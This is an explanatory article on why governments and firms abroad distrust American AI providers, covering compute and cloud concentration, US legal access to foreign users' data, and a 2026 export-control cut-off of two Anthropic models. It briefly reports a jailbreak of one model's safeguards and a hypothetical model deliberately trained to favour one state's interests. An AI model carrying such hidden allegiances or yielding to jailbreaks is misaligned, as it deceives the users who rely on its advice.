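# Foreign distrust of American AI providers and the turn to sovereign and open-weight alternatives

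## How the world came to depend on American AI, and three reasons to distrust it

Some governments, companies and citizens outside the United States doubt that the American firms behind most leading AI models will protect their data, keep serving them, or put their interests ahead of Washington's. These firms, known as providers, make their models available to others, usually as a paid online service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. This distrust has pushed several governments toward alternatives, including national language models, rules that favour domestic cloud companies, and models that anyone may download and run.

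People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the US and China largely control the infrastructure it runs on, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call those two "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". In Europe, more than 80% of chatbot users relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT in January 2026, according to Schaefer's *How the EU became a digital colony* (2026). Analysts had put the market share of Mistral, the French company that comes closest to the leaders, at around 2% in September 2025.

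### From the chat window down to the chip

When a doctor in a Lisbon hospital asks an American chatbot to summarise a patient's file, the request starts in an application, which may be the provider's own chat window or hospital software from a Portuguese firm. The application sends the text to an online interface, where the provider checks the account and can refuse the request or keep a record of it. Accepted requests go to the model, a very long list of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Running the model to get an answer is called inference. For the doctor's question, this takes a few seconds on specialised chips in a data centre, usually one run by a cloud company (a firm that rents out computing power).

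Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so the doctor can use the model only through a service that the developer can change or stop. An open-weight model's developer publishes the weights for download, though it may keep the training data and code secret. The hospital could then run the model on a machine in its basement and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as old discharge letters in Portuguese. Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are closed and American. Meta and other American companies pioneered open-weight releases, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in them, as Woodward and Rogoyski note.

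| Layer | Who mostly controls it | Whose law reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Any software firm, often a local one | The firm's own country |
| Online interface | The model's developer, or a cloud company that resells access | The US, for American providers |
| Weights | The developer if closed; anyone with a copy if open | The US for closed American models; for a downloaded copy, chiefly the country of whoever runs it |
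| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | The US, wherever the servers stand, plus the local state |
| Data centre | Cloud companies and local operators | The country where the building stands, plus the owner's home country |
| Chips | Nvidia and AMD as designers, TSMC in Taiwan as manufacturer | The US, including its export rules, plus Taiwan |

American law appears so often in the last column because it applies to American companies wherever their servers are. The Next Web's *Europe’s cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one* lists export controls, sanctions and executive mandates among the powers that can override an American cloud company's contract with a European customer, regardless of where the data are stored. The AI developers mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI gets it chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon,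 according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. So the Lisbon doctor's question may pass through three or four companies, all answerable to the US government, before an answer comes back.

The bottom layer is less American than the rest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on the advanced lithography machines needed to make these chips.

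Six layers are also a simplification. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, down to materials such as helium, and separates what each country's companies supply from what happens on its soil. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, and Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link proves that a government controls anything. An American data centre outside Lisbon gives Portugal leverage through its location and the US leverage through its owner. What either state can do with that leverage depends on its laws and its willingness to use them.

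### How much of the supply is American

Computing power is the easiest layer to measure, though the result depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the same research, gives 78% for the first half of 2026.

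At least three other figures for China's share are in circulation, and they do not contradict one another because they measure different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count of chip owners. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth, including smuggled chips and foreign machines that Chinese firms rent remotely. The share rises to 18% if one counts chips rather than their computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips.

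By any of these estimates, other countries have little of the world's AI computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the two producer states together hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Schaefer cites an estimate from RAND and the Centre for Future Generations that the EU has about 5% of the world's computing infrastructure. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

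American companies also dominate the European cloud market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the main "hyperscalers" (the industry's term for very large cloud companies), held 70% of it in mid-2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European companies had 15%, down from 29% in 2017. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold and the American companies took most of the growth. The largest European sellers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each.

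More than a year later, the three American providers still held over 70%, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reported in November 2026. The article takes its figures for European providers from a European Commission text of June 2026. Those figures match Synergy's exactly (29% in 2017, 15% in 2022, flat since), so both sets probably come from the same measurement. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission wants European providers to reach 30% by 2035, roughly their 2017 share.

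The cloud figures cover all rented computing, including payroll systems and web shops, so they are only a rough proxy for AI. The same three companies took 67% of cloud spending worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026), so Europe is not an unusually heavy buyer of American cloud services. European customers differ from American ones in that their supplier answers to a foreign government.

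Harry Law, a historian of AI at Cambridge whom Schaefer interviewed, thinks European machine learning research was level with American work well into the 2000s. Europe fell behind in the 2010s, when progress came to depend on training ever larger models on ever more chips. American technology companies had the money to do this, and American investors would tolerate losses that European ones would not. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, the US was in a position to profit. Success then brought in more capital, which paid for more infrastructure. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy, puts American cloud companies' investment in Europe alone at some €10 billion a quarter and calls it "an impossible hill to climb" for challengers.

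### Weaponised interdependence

Three years before ChatGPT came out, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to become lopsided in this way. This was nearly the opposite of the older liberal view, developed by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that countries tied together by trade and communication become vulnerable to each other, so that none can easily bully the rest, and that imbalances shrink with time. Farrell and Newman argued that networks grow hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections and because large operators are cheaper. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, not for political ends, but a government with authority over a hub can then use it against other countries.

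Their clearest case is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 1977 it linked roughly 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that left would have had almost no other banks to exchange instructions with.

A hub can give a state two kinds of power. The *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design in which one observer can watch everybody, lets the state see the information that passes through the hub. The *chokepoint effect* lets it limit or penalise others' use of the hub, or cut them off. Farrell and Newman say that either power requires physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let the state give the relevant order. The US met both conditions for SWIFT, but only together with its allies. For internet communications, it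 met both conditions for surveillance on its own, but in 2019 it had no institutions for demanding that another country lose access.

Closed AI models fit the theory's first condition well. Every request to one passes through a gateway run by an American company, and Washington can give that company orders without any ally's agreement, whereas Taiwan and the Netherlands would have a say over chips. AI has already gone further than the internet did on the second condition. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which led the company to switch them off worldwide.

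Farrell and Newman's argument fits AI less closely when it comes to switching providers. A bank cannot quit SWIFT unless other banks do too, but the Lisbon hospital can change chatbots on its own. This weakens each company's power over its customers, but it weakens the US government's power much less, because a customer who moves from OpenAI to Google still relies on a supplier under American jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman also exempt goods that many sellers offer and that need no network to deliver. An open-weight model comes close to meeting that description once it has been downloaded.

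### Three worries in one hospital

A hub gives a government the means to watch others or cut them off. European opinion about whether the American government would use those means shifted in 2025. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, describe a debate that was evenly divided until recently, with most EU governments reluctant to discriminate against American firms. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital laws he considered discriminatory against American technology. That November the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital rules. Neither threat involved surveillance or cutting off services, but according to Burwell and Propp, Washington's hostility and unpredictability led even the most transatlantic EU leaders to question American reliability.

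That general loss of trust covers three worries. The *data worry* is that American authorities will read what foreign users send. The *cut-off worry* is that Washington, or a provider under its pressure, will withdraw the service. The *allegiance worry* is that the model serves the American state in the answers it gives, or that its maker does so through its work for the government. Farrell and Newman's concept of the panopticon covers the data worry, and their concept of the chokepoint covers the cut-off worry. Their theory does not cover the allegiance worry, because a network like SWIFT passes on payment instructions that banks wrote, while a model writes its own text.

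In the Lisbon example, suppose an American court orders the provider to hand over everything it holds on one patient, and the provider complies. The chatbot still works and its summaries are as accurate as before, so only the worry about data has come true. The remedy is to keep readable records from the provider, either by removing names and other identifying details before sending the records or by running a model on machines that no American company controls. A guarantee of uninterrupted service would not help, and encryption helps less than it does with stored files because an ordinary model has to read the text to summarise it.

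Now suppose nobody reads the hospital's records, but one weekend Washington bars foreigners from using the model. On Monday the discharge letters do not get written. Keeping the records in Portugal does not help, because the hospital has lost access to the model. It needs either a guarantee of access that Washington will honour or a substitute that it has already tested on its own cases. The substitute must come from outside American jurisdiction or run as a downloaded copy on the hospital's own machines. A second American provider protects well only against ordinary breakdowns, such as the Amazon outage in October 2025 that, as Schaefer recounts, took systems at the European Commission offline.

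Suppose, finally, that the hospital runs an American open-weight model in its basement with no outside connection. No foreign authority can read the files or shut the model down. The model might still recommend American drugs over equally good European ones, or follow US health agencies where Portuguese guidance differs, because its developer trained it to. Backups and a locked server room would not reveal that bias. The hospital would have to compare the model's advice with that of its own doctors and of models from other countries, and then fine-tune the model or stop using it. The same checks would detect an accidental bias from mostly American training text, but they could not show whether a bias was deliberate. If the hospital objects to the developer's work for the American military, testing the model will not resolve the objection, and the hospital would have to switch to a different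 developer.

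## Whether American authorities can read foreign users' data

American authorities can compel an AI provider to hand over what it holds about a foreign user. If the Lisbon hospital uses an ordinary chatbot, that can include patients' records in readable form. The authorities rely mainly on two laws. Police and prosecutors use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress amended through the CLOUD Act in 2018 to cover data stored abroad. Intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lapsed in June 2026 but still binds providers.

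### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails that it kept in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. The Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. U.S.* sets out both positions. Microsoft stressed that the law used the word "warrant", and that warrants traditionally let officers seize things only on American territory. The government replied that this kind of warrant works like a subpoena, which obliges a company to produce whatever it controls, wherever it is stored. The appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Blurring The Line Between Foreign and Domestic* recounts that a year later a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Google to produce everything it could retrieve from the United States, because the disclosure would happen there.

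The U.S. Code now requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that this duty depends on whether the provider controls the data, regardless of where the server is. If staff in California can retrieve a file from Frankfurt, their employer controls it, even if another company owns the server. The outer limit of control is less clear, because some American courts look for a legal right to obtain the data, while others look for a practical ability to get it.

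Investigators seeking data under the CLOUD Act must still follow the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. They generally need a judge's warrant for the contents of communications, though the text allows a subpoena or a lesser court order for some stored material if they notify the customer. A subpoena is also enough to get a customer's name, session times, network address and payment details, and no one has to notify the customer. Investigators can also require a provider to preserve data it already has for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without a judge's approval.

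A provider has 14 days to challenge an order on the ground that it conflicts with foreign law. It must reasonably believe that the customer is a foreigner living abroad and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government", one that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU does not, so a provider ordered to disclose a Portuguese patient's chats cannot use this challenge to invoke the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The provider can still object that the order is defective or invoke comity, the older practice by which courts weigh another country's interests, but neither is guaranteed to block disclosure.

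An EU-US agreement would let providers with European customers file that motion, but the talks have stopped. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a paper that Microsoft helped fund, draws on workshops with officials, academics and companies. Participants said the negotiations were well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 and have been frozen since. Providers face conflicting duties. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is not by itself legal grounds for disclosing personal data from the EU. American law generally forbids American providers to give the contents of communications directly to foreign governments. Britain's agreement with the US is heavily used, but one participant said it had fallen short of expectations, partly because of limits on investigating the other country's nationals.

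### Section 702

Section 702 does not require suspicion of a crime. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists three conditions: the target must not be an American citizen, permanent resident or company, the agencies must reasonably believe that the target is abroad, and they must expect to obtain foreign intelligence. Foreign intelligence includes information about terrorism, sabotage and, since 2024, drug trafficking, as well as information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American foreign affairs. A trade negotiator in Lisbon could easily fall within that definition, though a radiologist there almost certainly would not unless someone of interest to the agencies wrote to her.

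The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the categories of intelligence and the agencies' procedures once a year. The agencies choose individual targets without the court's approval, and identify them by "selectors" such as an email address or a telephone number. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up about a fifth from 291,824 in 2024. It counted 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause against each one.

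The duty to assist is also broad. Since 2024, it has applied to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. An AI company's servers fit that description, as do those of the cloud company it rents computing power from.

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress first extended it by ten days, as Guariglia (2026) reported in *Keep Pushing* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Congress then extended it to 12 June. On 11 June the House of Representatives rejected another extension, and EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) predicted that day that the law would lapse. It then lapsed for the first time since 2008.

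Collection continued under existing directives to providers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), these remain binding until they expire, and the court can hold a company in contempt for ignoring them. The court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, and that authority ends on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). If Congress does nothing, the agencies will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Ordinary foreigners would gain the most from this requirement, because foreign governments meet it by definition.

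Congress may well restore the law sooner. As of 18 November, it had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The debate is mostly about whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. Even if Congress adds that requirement, officials could still search for a Portuguese user's messages without a warrant.

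### What EU transfer law settles

The GDPR lets organisations send personal data outside the EU only under conditions meant to keep the protection equivalent. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, after the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems complained about American surveillance. The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, rests on a European Commission decision of July 2023 and a 2022 presidential order that limits American surveillance and lets people in qualifying countries complain to a review body. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in September 2025 (Wery, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, 2025).

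The framework also relies on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under it. In 2026 the US Supreme Court gave the president more power to dismiss that agency's commissioners. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, declared the basis for transfers gone in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). Rath's *Datentransfers in die USA* (2026) reports that Schrems had announced a new lawsuit by 9 July. The EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission to assess the ruling. In November the American and European officials who run the framework said it was safe, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). The Court of Justice has overruled the European Commission on this subject twice, so the officials' confidence is weak evidence of what judges will decide.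 Transfers under the framework remain lawful until the court rules otherwise.

American authorities can still order the disclosure of data that was transferred lawfully. The framework determines whether the Lisbon hospital may send patient data to a certified American company. If the Court of Justice struck it down, the hospital would have a bigger compliance problem, but the provider would hold the same readable text as before. The 2022 order affects access more directly because it restricts what the agencies may do. ODNI cites a September 2025 review by an oversight board, which found that the agencies had updated their procedures to comply. The board had only one member at the time because Trump had dismissed its three Democrats that January. Written procedures are also limited evidence of what the agencies do in practice.

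### Prompts, files, chats and logs

Suppose the Lisbon doctor uploads a scan and pastes in a discharge letter. The scan, the letter and the model's answer are contents, for which investigators would normally get a warrant. Her email address and the times of her sessions are account records, which they can get with a subpoena. Logs can be either. A log of connection times is a record, but the copies of prompts that providers keep for a while to detect misuse are contents, and they may include a patient's whole history.

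Lawmakers wrote these categories for email and rented computing, and they fit chatbots awkwardly. One U.S. Code safeguard for stored contents applies to data that a provider holds "solely" to store or process for the customer, without permission to use it for other services. Read literally, that could exclude chats with a consumer chatbot whose terms let the company train new models on them. The safeguard would more clearly cover a hospital's chats if its contract forbids training. Section 702 fits chatbots more easily, because people often sign in with an email address, which is a standard selector. ODNI does not break down its targets by type of service, so its figures cannot show whether the agencies already collect chatbot prompts this way.

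American courts can order a provider to keep chats that users have deleted. On 13 May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise erase, including user-deleted chats, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

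The case shows that an American court can suspend a provider's deletion policy in a dispute that has nothing to do with the users. It is not an example of surveillance, since no government had asked for the data. But an investigator with a valid warrant that summer could have obtained chats that OpenAI would normally have deleted.

### Which remedies work

Providers usually begin by offering to store the data in a European data centre. This shortens the distance the data travel and can help with European rules, but it does not protect them from an American order that covers any data the provider controls, wherever they are stored. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French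 agreement. Under oath, Carniaux said he could not, but added that this had never happened. Microsoft examines such requests and contests those it considers unfounded, though it could lose in court.

The law firm Clifford Chance's *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that contracts, European data centres and customer-held encryption keys together largely address concerns about the CLOUD Act. Many of its examples come from Microsoft, and it does not explain how a contract could override a valid American order. It usefully points out that a European-owned company with American operations can also receive CLOUD Act orders.

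If an American company can instruct its European subsidiary's staff or log in to the subsidiary's systems, American courts have good reason to find that the parent controls the data. A board made up of EU nationals does not change that if the parent still writes the software and holds the administrator passwords. In the stronger "sovereign cloud" offers, a separate European company runs the service and the American supplier's access is cut off.

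Customer-held keys protect stored files. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can restore it, and a cloud company without the key can surrender only scrambled data. Messaging apps with end-to-end encryption work on the same principle. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* recounts that when Signal received a criminal subpoena in October 2026, it could supply only the account's creation date and last connection date. Signal encrypts conversations between users' phones, whereas a chatbot conversation has the provider's server at one end.

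That server needs readable text because a language model relies on patterns it learned in training, such as that "insulin" tends to appear near "diabetes", and good encryption removes those patterns. The server therefore decrypts the prompt first and holds a readable copy in memory while the model computes an answer. If the hospital holds the key, it has to release the key or send the text unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted numbers, but it is still far too slow for large models.

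Under zero retention, the provider agrees to discard prompts and answers once it has replied, which leaves investigators no archive to demand. This protects substantially against a CLOUD Act warrant for last month's chats. It protects less against Section 702, which lets the government direct a provider to help collect a target's communications as they arrive. The hospital also has to trust that the provider deletes everything, and should read the exceptions in the contract, particularly those for suspected misuse.

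Confidential computing is meant to keep the text from the provider even during those few seconds. A special area of the chip decrypts the prompt and blocks the machine's administrators from reading its memory. Before sending anything, the hospital's computer requests a signed statement from the chip of which software is running inside, a step called attestation. If the signature is valid and the software sends no copies elsewhere, the provider has no readable text to give anyone.

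The signature on the attestation is the weak point. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue announced TEE.fail, an attack in which they attached a cheap device to a server's memory, extracted secret keys and forged attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data centre operator has. The main chip designers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are also American. Confidential computing makes secret access much harder, but the hospital would still be relying on companies under American law.

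### From legal power to actual risk

Critics of American providers often conclude from the existence of these laws alone that foreign data are unsafe. That conclusion depends on five premises, some much better supported than others.

1. The provider is under American jurisdiction. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this is beyond dispute. It can also be true of a European company with an American office.

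2. The provider can read the data. For an ordinary chatbot this is true during every request, and for much longer if the provider stores chats. Zero retention narrows the window and well-built confidential computing can come close to shutting it.

3. An American agency wants this user's data and meets the legal test. This varies enormously. Investigators need a criminal case to get a warrant, and 349,823 intelligence targets are a tiny fraction of several billion internet users, even though the agencies also collect what other people write to those targets. A foreign ministry, an arms manufacturer or an energy company has far more reason to worry than a hospital.

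4. The provider will comply. It may contest the order, but with no EU-US agreement its grounds are narrow, and refusing a valid order means contempt of court. Carniaux's answer to the senators was an accurate account of that position.

5. The disclosure does harm that nobody can put right afterwards. The person concerned often never learns of it. Europeans can use the complaint procedure from the 2022 order, but the reply does not reveal whether any surveillance took place. How much harm follows depends on the contents, and a negotiating brief and a request for a cake recipe are very different losses.

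Defenders of the providers point out that the published numbers of government requests are low. This is a good answer to the third premise, at least for criminal cases, and should reassure most private users. It is a weaker answer for intelligence work. American law lets companies publish the number of FISA demands only in broad bands and after a delay, so a customer cannot tell from the published figures whether its own sector is a target. Low numbers also reflect past policy. A government buying a system for ten years has to consider what a future administration might do with the same powers, and the loss of trust since 2025 adds to that concern.

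As defenders also point out, European states have similar powers. Since 18 August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed police and prosecutors in one member state to send production orders directly to providers in another, and to foreign companies that serve the EU. DFRLab notes that the regulation handles conflicts of law through the same kind of loose balancing test as the CLOUD Act. European governments therefore cannot consistently object to cross-border orders as such, though their citizens can object to being subject to a state where they have no vote and fewer rights than its residents. If the Lisbon hospital moved its chatbot to a Portuguese company with no American business or suppliers, Portuguese police could still get a warrant for the patients' records, but the patients could fight it in a Portuguese court.

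## Whether Washington can cut off foreign users

Washington can cut off foreign users of an American AI model within hours. It did so on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. The ban's legality is still disputed, as is what it should mean for a hospital or ministry that depends on American AI.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix security holes in software. Foreign governments wanted it for the same work. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed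 signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of talks.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States and Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, though it kept its older models online.

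The government and Anthropic give different accounts of the cause. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

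Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak had turned up minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later reported tests in which eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, reproduced the most serious result. If that is right, the order kept very little from a hostile government, at least for this one technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the finding, but the government has not published any evidence that refutes it.

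Another reason may have been that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a report mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Its main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Chatham House notes that all of them were American. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model again, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

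Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer to regain Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still "coordinating" the timing with the government on the day the controls ended.

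### How an export law came to cover a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company that receives an order normally complies before contesting it.

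BIS usually publishes a rule that lists the items it controls. An "is informed" letter is quicker because the department privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, typically about particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners rather than particular customers.

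*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing this, but it knows of no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

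The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a Portuguese engineer in Boston counts as exporting it to Portugal. The rule exempts permanent residents.

All of this assumes that something was exported. When the Lisbon doctor asks Fable 5 to summarise a discharge letter, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on weights would not affect her. The model's answer does cross the Atlantic. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably covers an answer that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. A discharge summary plainly falls outside that definition. To bar the doctor, the department has to argue either that any use of the model is an export, or that the safeguards are too weak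 to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones and the department must therefore block both.

The first argument contradicts what BIS had been telling companies for 17 years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server does not receive an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that this applied only if the foreigner could not download the software or receive its code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed his letter.

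Members of Congress had also concluded that the law had a gap. They wrote the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Sen. McCormick's office, 2025) says that the 2018 law "does not explicitly address remote access". The House sponsor went further in *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026), stating that physical export controls as written do not apply to remote access. Together with the bureau's own opinions, the bill makes the government's reading look like the weaker one, though it does not prove that BIS lacked the power, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

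A court could settle the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in June to overturn the department's order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick then withdrew the order, and American courts seldom rule on orders that no longer apply. The 2018 law also exempts export decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A challenger must therefore argue that the department had no authority at all, or that it violated the Constitution.

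### The rule Washington already had

Washington had tried to control the export of AI models before the June order. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would require companies to get licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Most companies had until 15 May to comply.

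The control on weights was public and fairly narrow. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, it applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open-weight models, and companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule covered copies of weights, not remote use, so it would not have interrupted the Lisbon hospital's chatbot.

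Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it considered a burden on American companies, but it did not formally repeal it. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic 13 months later, the regulations still contained a dormant control on weights, with a published threshold and an exemption that favoured allies. Instead of using that control, he sent a private letter with no published threshold or exemption for allies.

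BIS finally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule regulates remote access for the first time, but only access to chips. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim is to stop such companies from renting abroad the chips they may not buy. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote use without overturning it. European customers still have no published answer on whether querying an American model counts as an export.

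Congress has not settled the question either. In the spring, The Lobby's bill tracker *Remote Access Security Act* listed the bill of that name as before the Senate Banking Committee. The bill is unlikely to help foreign customers much, because it would give BIS the power its critics say it lacked in June and so make a second order easier to defend.

Some members of Congress have asked for limits on the power. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which are listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide.

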